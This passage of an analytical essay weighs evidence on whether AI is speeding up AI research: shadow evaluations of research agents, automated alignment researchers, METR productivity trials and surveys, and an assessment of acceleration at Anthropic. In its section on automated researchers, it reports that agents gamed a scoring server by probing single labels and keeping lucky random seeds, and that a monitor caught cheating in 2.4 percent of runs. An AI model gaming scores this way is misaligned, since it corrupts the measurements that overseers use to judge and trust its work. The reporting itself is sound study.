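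A simpler explanation is that these programs lack feedback on whether their changes are improvements. The original Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed as a mathematical ideal, may rewrite itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Nobody knows how to get such proofs for useful changes to a real AI system, so the builders of recent systems use test scores instead. Progress then depends on whether people can keep supplying tests that reward real improvements.

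### AI as an independent researcher

Most benchmarks of AI research ability cannot measure whether an agent chooses a good question or notices that its whole approach has failed. RE-Bench consists of seven research engineering problems, MLE-Bench consists of 75 data-science competitions, and PostTrainBench gives an agent a fixed amount of time to make a small language model better at answering questions. A computer scores each result. Agents have beaten human experts on some tasks of this kind, such as speeding up the training of a model about as capable as GPT-2.

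Some developers have submitted AI-written papers to human reviewers instead. The system AI Scientist-v2 produced three papers for a conference workshop in 2025, and one scored above the threshold for acceptance. Reviewers are inconsistent, though. When the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that a second committee would reject about half of the papers the first had accepted. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only those that were accepted.

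Kirgis and colleagues, led from Princeton, tried a third method, which they call a shadow evaluation. They took the central question of a good but unpublished paper, gave it to an AI agent that couldn't look up the answer, and had researchers who had written the paper grade the result as they would a conference submission. They did this with two papers. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of credits for running the model, and further credits for experiments.

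Both papers failed clearly. On a scale from 1 to 6, one got a 2 and the other a 1.

The first question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The agent planned 42 hours of exploration, but it settled on a method after five, when the first of three candidates gave some positive results. A later comparison with a rival method overturned the agent's main claim. David Africa, who graded the paper, found the experiments "bizarre" and thought the agent had hand-picked the personality traits it studied. The agent had used little more than a third of its credits.

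The second question was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving data unlike its training data. The agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within fourteen hours, mostly after small tests on artificially altered data. It had 110 hours left, but it never tried a fundamentally different approach and instead wrote a paper arguing that no detector of this kind could work. Viet Nguyen, the grader, called that conclusion a "huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

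In both runs, the agent had its drafts reviewed by another copy of the model, which rejected every one and raised many of the objections the human graders later made. The agent responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims. It didn't start again, although it had the time and money to.

The agent handled the engineering very well. It ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing servers and produced two complete papers, though both were over the page limit. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey beforehand had expected it to get stuck on errors it couldn't fix. Kirgis and colleagues found no attempt to hide or misrepresent results, and the agent dropped its more attractive claims when the evidence went against them.

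To check whether the software around the model had caused the problems, they repeated the second experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. This agent made the opposite budgeting mistake and spent all $3,000 in just over two days. It did find a real dataset to work with, but its paper had most of the same faults.

Two questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions their own way. Some members of the core team disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. I don't think this kind of bias could reduce a strong paper's score to 1, and the unspent credits suggest that a bigger budget wouldn't have produced a strong paper. The experiment also lacks a human comparison. The original authors spent months on their papers, and nobody knows how many good researchers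 would produce something publishable in six days.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

Anthropic got a very different result in April 2026. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the open AI safety problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. The weak model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise AI systems cleverer than themselves. The score is 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would have if trained on correct answers.

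Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97. The cost was about $18,000.

The comparison favors the agents because the human baseline came from adjusting existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and submit unlimited attempts to the server that scored them. Some agents used the server to cheat. One trick was to change a single answer and infer the correct label from whether the score rose. Another was to train the same model from many random starting points and keep the one that scored best by luck.

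New data gives a fairer test. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method, developed on chat data, scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, where its score was about twice the human baseline. The second-best method worked on mathematics but made programming performance worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's real training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect their trial was too simple, but they also say the agents tend to exploit quirks of the models and data they work with.

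A follow-up in August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), got further. Its agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, tackled ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. Each method got about half an hour of training on one chip. To score well, a method had to improve three to five benchmarks at once without making the model noticeably worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. The agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap to a perfect score. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

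Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on average, and the human proposals closed 20 percent. The comparison was unfair to the researchers, because each had at most eight hours and never saw how their idea performed, while the agents went through more than 150 methods in one run. It is harder to dismiss the finding that agents starting from a human researcher's idea did no better than agents choosing their own direction.

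Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model. In 60 hours, using only about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the version that Anthropic released. With little help, one AI had trained another to behave better on ten measured failures, which is fairly close to the loop in Good's argument. But nobody asked Sonnet 5 to make Opus 4.8 more capable, and we can't tell from this result whether it could have.

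### Reading a stall and reading a success

The tasks, rather than the models, explain the difference between Princeton's results and Anthropic's. Princeton's agents ran on Opus 4.8 and failed both shadow evaluations. Anthropic's successful agents in August ran on the same model, and its agents in April ran on the older Opus 4.6. Anthropic's agents received a score after every attempt, but nobody could score how promising the Princeton agents' research direction was.

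Anthropic acknowledges that it picked a problem "unusually well-suited to automation". Its success is therefore weak evidence about research that lacks a quick and trustworthy score. Testing a new idea for a frontier model can require an expensive training run, and the score may still not measure what users care about. The agents also tried to cheat, which is another problem with relying on scores. In August a monitoring system found cheating attempts in 2.4 percent of the runs. Chen and colleagues excluded those runs, but the system could have missed others.

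It is just as easy to read too much into the failures. EURISKO stalled partly because its only knowledge was what Lenat had typed in, a limitation modern models don't have. In the shadow evaluations, trial runs with the model's step-by-step reasoning switched off produced papers so poor that Kirgis and colleagues didn't send them to the graders. The later papers were better, though still bad, which suggests that at least some of the weakness lies in the model and will shrink. Anthropic had also limited its stronger Fable 5 model's abilities in frontier AI research, so the team couldn't test the best model of the time as a researcher.

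They asked Fable 5 to improve the software around the research agent, using the records of the failed trial runs. This small attempt at self-improvement failed in a familiar way. The model made sweeping changes based on a single example, and none of them fixed the main problems.

If AI can learn to judge research reliably, it could supply the score that open-ended research lacks. Companies could then train agents against that score, as they already do in mathematics and programming. The AI reviewers in the shadow evaluations rejected both papers, which were bad, but a reviewer that rejects everything would have done the same. Giving the same reviewers a mixture of strong and weak papers would cost little and would show whether they can tell them apart.

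AI companies also may not need much open-ended research. If most progress comes from many small improvements that a computer can score, agents like Anthropic's could make a large share of them even if they remain poor at choosing research questions. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier development consists of such improvements.

### Two arguments from practice

In about 2022, the machine-learning researcher Beren Millidge looked for evidence in everyday practice. In his post *Evidence on recursive self-improvement from current ML*, he borrows Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor and asks whether each extra unit of intelligence lets a system produce more than one further unit.

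Millidge's main evidence was the scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction errors fall as it gets more data and computing power. Each improvement of the same size takes more data and computing power than the last, so he thought a rapid takeoff from scaling alone was unlikely. The laws also hold over a huge range of model sizes, so he saw little reason to expect a sudden change just above human level. Models had begun to improve by training on their own best answers, but he guessed, with 65 percent confidence, that repeating this would bring diminishing returns. Attempts to have computers design better learning methods had produced nothing in wide use.

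The scaling laws are weaker evidence than they look, because they describe what happens when people give the *same* method more computing power, whereas an AI researcher would look for a better method. Millidge also saw that a small drop in prediction errors might bring a large gain in useful ability, in which case the laws don't show how much even scaling would help. His guess about self-training has held up reasonably well where nothing outside the model checks the answers. His remark about automated design has held up worst, now that code written by AlphaEvolve helps to train Gemini. He half expected this, noting that models were getting good at programming and might soon write better tools for machine learning.

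Nathan Lambert's more recent argument for "lossy" self-improvement, in Interconnects, starts from much stronger models. He expects friction to make progress look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

Part of the friction arises because agents are good at improving one measure, while a leading model has to be good at many things. Lambert estimates that over 90 percent of the difficulty of the final training stage lies in the last 1 to 3 percent of performance, which has to be gained without making the model worse at other things. He remembers the excitement over automated machine learning when he was a doctoral student, from 2017 to 2022, but the technique never changed his job. He expects language models to have a larger effect, but not to replace the best researchers soon.

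He also doubts that companies can make good use of huge numbers of agents. One researcher can get a lot out of three or four. Some can manage 30 or 40, but few people could think of 300 worthwhile tasks a day, and he expects AI managers to run into the same limit. Finally, people will still decide who gets billions of dollars' worth of computing power, though he thinks this will slow progress only slightly.

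Anthropic's August agents improved several measures at once without obvious damage, which Lambert's argument suggests should be hard. But the researchers used only three tests of general ability, far fewer than a released model has to pass. The results from the April agents support Lambert's point about the number of agents. They soon converged on similar ideas and made much less progress unless the researchers gave each one a different starting point. But a vague hint was enough to keep their ideas different, and the agents did worse when people prescribed the steps of their work, so the shortage of human instructions may matter less than Lambert thinks.

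One of Lambert's readers replied that models can generate an almost unlimited supply of useful mathematical data, which would remove the complexity he worries about. That works best where a computer can check the answers, so it doesn't help much with the judgement that agents lacked in the shadow evaluations. Another Interconnects reader asked whether the friction is fixed or "just today's bottleneck". The answer matters because in Tadepalli's model human-only work doesn't prevent self-sustaining acceleration if it shrinks quickly enough. Kirgis and colleagues plan further shadow evaluations with newer models, including Fable 5. If those agents still stick to their first idea after a dozen rejections, Lambert's friction will look much more permanent.

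## Measuring how much AI helps researchers

An AI agent that fails as an independent researcher can still make human researchers more productive. A good measure of this uplift would help show how much research effort rises as AI becomes more capable. Cunningham and colleagues had to rely on an estimate of that increase by Anthropic's staff, so their conclusion about the whole feedback loop depends partly on people's ability to judge how much AI helps them.

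Someone who does the same task twice, once with AI and once without, already knows the task the second time. In a randomised trial, researchers therefore choose at random which tasks people do with AI, then compare the average times with and without it. Asking people how much AI helps is cheaper, but while they usually know how long a task took, they can only guess how long it would have taken without AI.

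### The 2025 trial

METR showed how bad those guesses can be in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 programmers who contribute to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to improve. The programmers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

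Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether AI was allowed for each task. The 246 tasks took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and logged their own hours.

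Listing the tasks before the coin flip matters because it keeps AI use from changing what counts as a task. Earlier field studies found gains of 14 to 51 percent, but they counted lines of code or changes submitted. AI can raise those counts even if the work goes no faster, by making code wordier or leading people to split one job into several.

The tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Among outside experts, economists had predicted a saving of 39 percent and machine-learning specialists 38 percent.

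The 19 percent slowdown is no longer a good measure of what AI can do. The models are long out of date, fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before, and people who know a huge project very well are probably among the hardest to help. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown, found evidence for five and against six, and warned against applying the result to other settings or later models. The gap of about 40 percentage points between the developers' estimates and the measured effect remains more useful. The developers had only just finished the work when they made those estimates, and they still got the direction of the effect wrong.

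### Why the trial became hard to repeat

In August 2025 METR (2026) began a new trial with 57 developers, who supplied more than 800 tasks. The ten who had taken part in the original trial took 18 percent less time with AI than without it, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The 47 newcomers took 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include zero, and METR thinks both estimates probably understate the speedup.

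By then many developers refused to take part if it meant doing half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people too. Among those who did join, 30 to 50 percent said they held some tasks back because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it.

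A few such omissions can badly distort the estimate. Suppose a hypothetical developer has nine tasks that each take two hours by hand, and AI saves 5 percent of that time. A tenth task takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. Using AI would cut her total time for all ten by about half. If she leaves the tenth out of the trial, the measured saving will be only 5 percent.

The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, looked for large gains among the tasks that developers submitted. The estimated speed-up was 6 percent overall, 12 percent on tasks where developers had expected AI to save a lot of time, and 25 percent for the developer who gained most. Gains were larger where developers expected them, which fits METR's explanation. But they were far below tenfold, so any gains that large must be in tasks that developers didn't submit.

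Tasks had also become harder to time, because developers would start an agent on one task, work on something else while it ran, and then struggle to say how long the first task had taken. One developer completed none of the tasks that the coin flip assigned to be done without AI.

METR is considering shorter trials with better pay, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks. Fixed tasks would stop developers from choosing what to work on, but would be less like real work. METR could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then have no reason to hold back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join, and the trial would need more developers to detect the same effect.

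Researchers can also estimate how much AI helps from records of what agents did. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimates that seven of METR's technical staff cut the time they spent on tasks done with Claude Code by a factor of 1.5 to 13. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the true gain, because people choose to use an agent where it helps and may use it for tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

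### What people report

Surveys avoid the recruitment problem because respondents don't have to give anything up. In an early Anthropic survey, staff reported using Claude in 60 percent of their work and estimated that it made them 50 percent more productive, and later estimates are much higher.

METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, academics and company founders, between February and April 2026 and published the results in May. In March, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams. That autumn, Anthropic's staff answered informal polls on Slack, and The Indian Express reported the result.

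| Asked in 2026 | Who answered | What they estimated | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–April | 349 technical workers | value of their work with AI, compared with no AI | 1.4 to 2 times |
| February–April | the same people | speed at which they did their tasks | 3 times |
| March | 130 Anthropic research staff | output with Claude Mythos Preview, compared with no AI | about 4 times |
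| Autumn | Anthropic staff, informally | productivity with the best internal model, compared with no AI | about 12 times |

The right-hand column can't be read as a trend, because the people, the models and the questions all changed between rows. The questions alone make a large difference. A researcher might spend nine tenths of her week working as she always has, and one tenth using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Measured by speed, she has done 0.9 + 3 = 3.9 weeks' work in a week. But if the website is worth only as much as what she would otherwise have done in that half-day, the value of her week hasn't changed.

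METR therefore asked about value in three ways: how long equally valuable work would have taken without AI, how many copies of the respondent without AI the team would have to hire as a replacement, and what fraction of the value the respondent would have produced without AI. The answers about time and about the fraction should have matched, but they didn't. METR expected the number of copies to be higher, because people working in parallel get in each other's way, but it wasn't clearly higher. Many respondents may have just put a number on their general impression of how helpful AI is.

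Other evidence also suggests that respondents exaggerated. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more of the questions. METR could examine the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who know the 2025 trial well, gave lower estimates than any other group. Looking back to March 2025, respondents gave a median estimate of 1.3 times, close to the gain that developers in the trial believed they were getting while AI was slowing them down. The respondents do different work from those developers, so their estimates may have been right. But only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply.

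Anthropic's fourfold figure is harder to interpret, because the company didn't publish the details of the survey. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, lists several things the figure could mean. AI might be as useful as having every employee do four hours' work in each hour, meetings included. It might be as useful as having four times as many employees, which would help much less. Or the work employees did last week with AI might have taken four weeks without it, which could be true even if nobody would have spent that long on it. In April 2026, Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that AI was making everyone work four times as fast. Its rough guess was about 1.55 times.

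The twelvefold figure is double what staff had reported a few months earlier with a model called Claude Mythos 5. METR saw these polls while investigating Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered them very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers. The fourfold figure also came from a Slack poll, so it deserves similar caution.

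### A staff survey as evidence of low risk

Surveys can also make AI look less capable than it is. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued, mainly from a survey of 16 employees, that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research. METR criticised this in May in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. People who put the chance at 1 percent had to choose the same answer as those who put it at 49 percent, although the two estimates have very different implications for safety.

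Five of the 16 at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, but not the eleven whose answers were reassuring, and then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly said this, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Anthropic also told staff at the start of the survey that it was one of the main inputs for ruling the danger in or out, and the table with the crucial question covered abilities "we don't expect to see".

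METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone in the follow-ups, and it agreed that the risk was very low. But it based that view on other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any credible report of the model automating a field of research during months of public use. It also thought Anthropic's question was too narrow, because AI could speed up progress enormously without automating all of the research.

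### Eight times as much code

Counting what engineers produce avoids asking anyone to imagine working without AI. At Anthropic, the amount of code merged into the company's shared software per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024, then rose eightfold by the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code but not its quality.

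Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to work out how much extra research the extra code represents, though some of his colleagues disagree with him. He assumed that coding used to take half of a researcher's time and that AI helps only with coding. If code and other work combine according to the Cobb–Douglas formula, as labour and chips did in the earlier models, eight times as much code makes a researcher about 2.8 times (√8) as productive.

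The result hardly depends on using the Cobb–Douglas formula. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers would move their time away from coding, so they must have become more than 20 times as fast at it to produce eight times as much code. If code is a good substitute, they would spend most of their time on it, and a much smaller gain in speed would be enough. When code output rises about eightfold, the two effects almost cancel, and the estimate stays between about 2.75 and 2.9 for a wide range of assumptions. It drops to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up high-stakes code less than routine code.

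All of this assumes that a line of AI-written code is as good as a line of human code. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing by a middle value of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold increase in code to 4.4-fold, and the gain in research to about twofold. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than that, because AI was already writing most of the code when the count was 2.5 times the old level, and the count then rose to 5.8 and 8 times that level over the next two quarters.

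Some of the new code may be good but not worth much. For example, Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to draw a diagram of how all the tasks in a project depend on one another, and to redo a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. People may also write more code because it has become fun. One reader of Kwa's note said they tested product ideas faster than before but found good ones about as often. After these corrections, Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents make Anthropic's researchers around 2.5 times as productive. He assumes that AI doesn't help with the rest of their work, so the estimate would be too low if it does.

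### From one researcher to a whole company

Even an accurate figure for coding says little about how fast a project moves. Suppose a ten-week project consists of five weeks of coding and five weeks of everything else. AI makes the coding 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. The coding now takes less than half a week, the project takes 5.4 weeks, and the whole goes about 1.85 times as fast:

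1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ 12 + 0.5) ≈ 1.85

If coding takes half the time on a research project, eliminating that time would make the project go only twice as fast. A researcher who says AI makes her 12 times as productive may be thinking only of the coding.

Projects also have to wait for experiments. If this one includes another ten weeks of waiting for training runs, AI shortens it from 20 weeks to 15.4, which makes it only 1.3 times as fast. The researcher can start a second project while she waits, but its experiments will also have to wait if the company's chips are already busy.

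However, this arithmetic assumes that she keeps doing the same kind of project, and AI makes new kinds worth trying. Consider an analysis that would take 20 hours by hand and takes two with AI. If she would never have done it by hand but sensibly chooses to do it with AI, it is worth less than 20 hours of her usual work but at least two, so her real gain is somewhere between nothing and tenfold. A survey about speed would show the full tenfold gain, while a calculation that covers only her old projects would leave the analysis out.

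Anthropic's code count suggests that the mix of work has changed. If every project still needed code and other work in the old proportions, people could do at most twice as many projects even if coding took no time, so the amount of code could at most double. An eightfold rise means that either at least three quarters of the code is padding or people are doing things they wouldn't have done before. If the extra code is as useful as the Cobb–Douglas formula implies, making coding 12 times as fast makes a researcher about 3.5 times as productive, compared with 1.85 times if the mix of work stayed the same.

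A company's progress also depends on its chips. Redwood Research assumes that research speed is proportional to staff speed to the power 0.55 and computing power to the power 0.45. Making staff four times as fast, with the same chips, then makes research about 2.15 times as fast. Redwood Research estimates that about two thirds of AI progress comes from research and the rest from larger training runs, so AI progress as a whole becomes about 1.75 times as fast. Making staff twelve times as fast would make AI progress almost three times as fast, but Redwood Research is unsure of the exponents, and the values it finds plausible give a speedup of anywhere from 1.7 to 4.1 times.

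None of these calculations counts research that agents do on their own, which could speed up a company without making any one employee more productive. There is also no agreement on how much uplift would be alarming. Anthropic said in April that doubling its overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it was seeing, which would be about fortyfold if it meant the fourfold figure. By Redwood Research's formula, doubling progress would take only about 5.3-fold uplift. METR examined the company's records that autumn and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. If AI caused all of that acceleration, the formula implies that it made staff at most about five times as fast, less than half of what they reported on Slack.

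## Checking whether progress inside AI companies has sped up

One way to find out whether an AI company has sped up is to compare how fast its models improve now with how fast they used to improve. This is simpler than adding up the hours that individual researchers save, and it also counts the research that agents do on their own.

This check has two steps, which people often confuse. *Detection* means finding out whether the rate of progress has changed, and *attribution* means finding out how much of the change AI caused. Models' scores will also rise faster if a company buys chips faster, hires better people or discovers a better way to train its models. So the rate of progress could double even if AI contributed little to the increase.

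### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The main attempt at both steps is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their assessment a week later. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data.

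In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces METR's list of what it saw. The list includes test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, and internal documents about research AI had done by itself. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff, but they did not discuss the most sensitive topics.

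METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration.

METR explains that a marked acceleration would be surprising, because returns diminish and progress depends so much on computing power (*Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the assessment). Members of the team still disagreed after seeing the internal evidence, but most accepted the twofold figure.

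### Detecting the change

The public part of the case relies on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR fitted one line to the scores of Anthropic's models before October 2025 and another to the scores since then. The second line rises 1.9 times as fast as the first, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Assuming that the old line would otherwise have stayed straight, Anthropic made about two years of progress in one.

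METR also did the analysis in other ways and got results from 1.1 to 2.9. Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that almost every version gave a result of around two.

Some of the steepness comes from models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. The Indian Express lists three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7 in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models.

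Ord reads the same graph differently. In spring 2026 Anthropic's scores rose sharply with Claude Mythos Preview, which came from a much bigger training run than earlier models. A bigger run usually brings a one-off jump in ability. According to Rodriguez, once Ord allows for that jump, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

A company that bought one unusually large training run, and otherwise sped up modestly, would look on a one-year graph as if it had doubled its pace. METR's new line rises by about 29 points a year, so the old one must have risen by about 15. Suppose, for illustration, that 8 of last year's 29 points came from a single jump of this kind. The other 21 points are 1.4 times the old rate.

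In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the forum user dprkay redrew METR's graph to see how much the choice of lines matters. A jump at Mythos followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as the old one fits the scores quite well. If the steeper line starts ten weeks after the jump, to give researchers time to put the new model to use, it is 1.69 times as steep. A jump with no change in slope doesn't fit. So the scores support some lasting acceleration, but they aren't precise enough to distinguish a slope increase of 1.6 times from one of 1.9 times, and dprkay points out that the error bars are very big.

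The Mythos run may not have been unusually large. The blog post *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* guesses from Anthropic's supply of chips that the run took about 10^27 calculations, roughly in line with the industry's long-run trend. If the size of runs grows in occasional jumps around a steady trend, the older period had such jumps too, and removing only the latest one biases the comparison against a speed-up. But the post also allows that the run may have been large for Anthropic, in which case it expected later models to return to a slower pace, perhaps still faster than the old one.

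Another objection is that Anthropic may have been catching up. When METR included models from all developers in the comparison, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. (Ord's figure is the same by coincidence.) METR suggests that Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make its later progress look fast by comparison. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks, in which case Anthropic's scores understate its models' abilities.

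Tadepalli used public data to check this objection. Rodriguez reports that Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on METR's result but ended up convinced by it. A sceptic's change of mind is some evidence, but public data can't include the unreleased models, so his check is stronger evidence that there was a speed-up than of how large it was.

All these figures also come from tasks that are easy to grade. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks give a badly misleading picture of messy work. In OpenAI's data on real internal tasks, the length of tasks its models could handle grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's time-horizon trend predicts. Naam uses little Anthropic data because the company hasn't published anything as detailed. Progress on messy work at Anthropic may therefore have doubled in speed or sped up by much less.

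Benchmarks can also understate acceleration. METR notes that AI's scores on mathematics tests haven't accelerated much, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Anthropic's models also nearly always succeed on a growing share of the tasks in its benchmarks, which leaves less room for further progress to show.

### Deciding how much AI caused

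METR had Anthropic's figures for each kind of training, and says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic has been using more and more computing power all along, but steady growth in computing power would produce a steady rise in AECI. To explain the acceleration, computing power would have had to grow faster than before.

That doesn't rule out one-off effects of a big training run, since a run can be on trend and still raise scores abruptly. Nor does it rule out other explanations unrelated to AI. METR's report quotes 11 Anthropic researchers, and dprkay counted two who mentioned hiring as a leading cause. Another favoured an explanation other than AI, but Anthropic blacked out what it was.

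Moving chips from safety research to capabilities research would also make a company's models improve faster, without any help from AI. METR planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between the two, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR reached any conclusion.

The public evidence that AI caused most of the speed-up is mainly about timing. Progress sped up around October 2025, when Claude was becoming good enough to write code by itself for hours. One researcher told METR that people now find very promising directions by giving Claude ten ideas and seeing what works. According to Anthropic figures that Rodriguez cites, the share of the company's research work that Claude did from start to finish, with people supervising, rose from almost none early in 2026 to about a quarter by August. METR says Claude still can't make highly significant contributions by itself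 to the most important parts of training, though researchers see "signs of life".

METR believes other factors played a large role in the acceleration in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. The 80 percent describes the acceleration in October 2026, and it is a share of the *extra* progress. If Anthropic is moving at twice its old rate, AI adds 80 percent of the old rate and everything else adds 20 percent. The table shows how much AI adds under other combinations, treating the causes as if their effects simply add up.

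| Rate compared with before | AI caused half of the increase | AI caused 80 percent of the increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 20% of the old rate | 32% |
| 2 times | 50% | 80% |
| 3 times | 100% | 160% |

The highest figure is eight times the lowest, and METR's stated uncertainty doesn't exclude either. The errors in detection and attribution each look tolerable alone, but they multiply when the two steps are combined.

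### An earlier acceleration

AI progress had already sped up once, before coding agents were good enough to be the cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) examined four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon, a combination of mathematics tests, and a programming benchmark called WeirdML. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data for each measure, from a straight line to a curve that becomes infinite at a definite date. It then checked how well each curve predicted later results, mainly those of the next six months, and repeated this as it added more data.

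This is a better test than asking which curve best fits the whole record, because a flexible curve can always fit the data used to draw it.

Three of the four measures had accelerated. Overall, two straight lines gave the best predictions, one for ordinary language models and one for reasoning models, which began to appear in 2024. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But several accelerating curves predicted individual measures about as well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a growth rate.

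WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools, and companies haven't focused their training on that kind of work. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a change. The three measures that did accelerate are mostly about programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can train models directly.

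In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger uses the earlier acceleration to challenge METR's explanation of the later one. Looking at each company separately, nostalgebraist found that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's progress didn't accelerate until late 2025, when it sped up by a similar factor of about two. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. Perhaps Anthropic simply got the same benefit from training its models to reason that OpenAI had got a year earlier.

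This is a strong objection because it weakens one of the arguments for crediting AI with the speed-up. Rodriguez says that hiring, new data or a breakthrough may have started Anthropic's speed-up but can't explain why it has lasted. But OpenAI's scores also kept rising along their steeper line, apparently because of a new way of training. In METR's own account, other causes started the acceleration and AI later sustained it. That is possible, but only if AI replaced the other causes without changing the graph much.

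If coding agents double the pace of research, progress at OpenAI should have accelerated a second time, since its researchers also use agents heavily. The benchmark scores that nostalgebraist examined show little sign of this.

Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, would be a good place to look for a second acceleration. It comes before a model learns to reason, so if a company's models suddenly began to improve much faster at prediction, reasoning methods couldn't easily explain it. This would show that progress had sped up, but not that AI was the cause, because a breakthrough by people could have the same effect.

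Revenue is an alternative to benchmarks, because customers pay for work that a test may not cover. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, from spring 2026, adds up the revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini. The total grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Its growth sped up because Anthropic, the faster-growing company, became a larger part of the total. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year all along, and Anthropic about tenfold. Similarly, an industry-wide graph of capability can steepen when a fast-improving company takes the lead, even if no company's progress has sped up.

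### The evidence Anthropic removed

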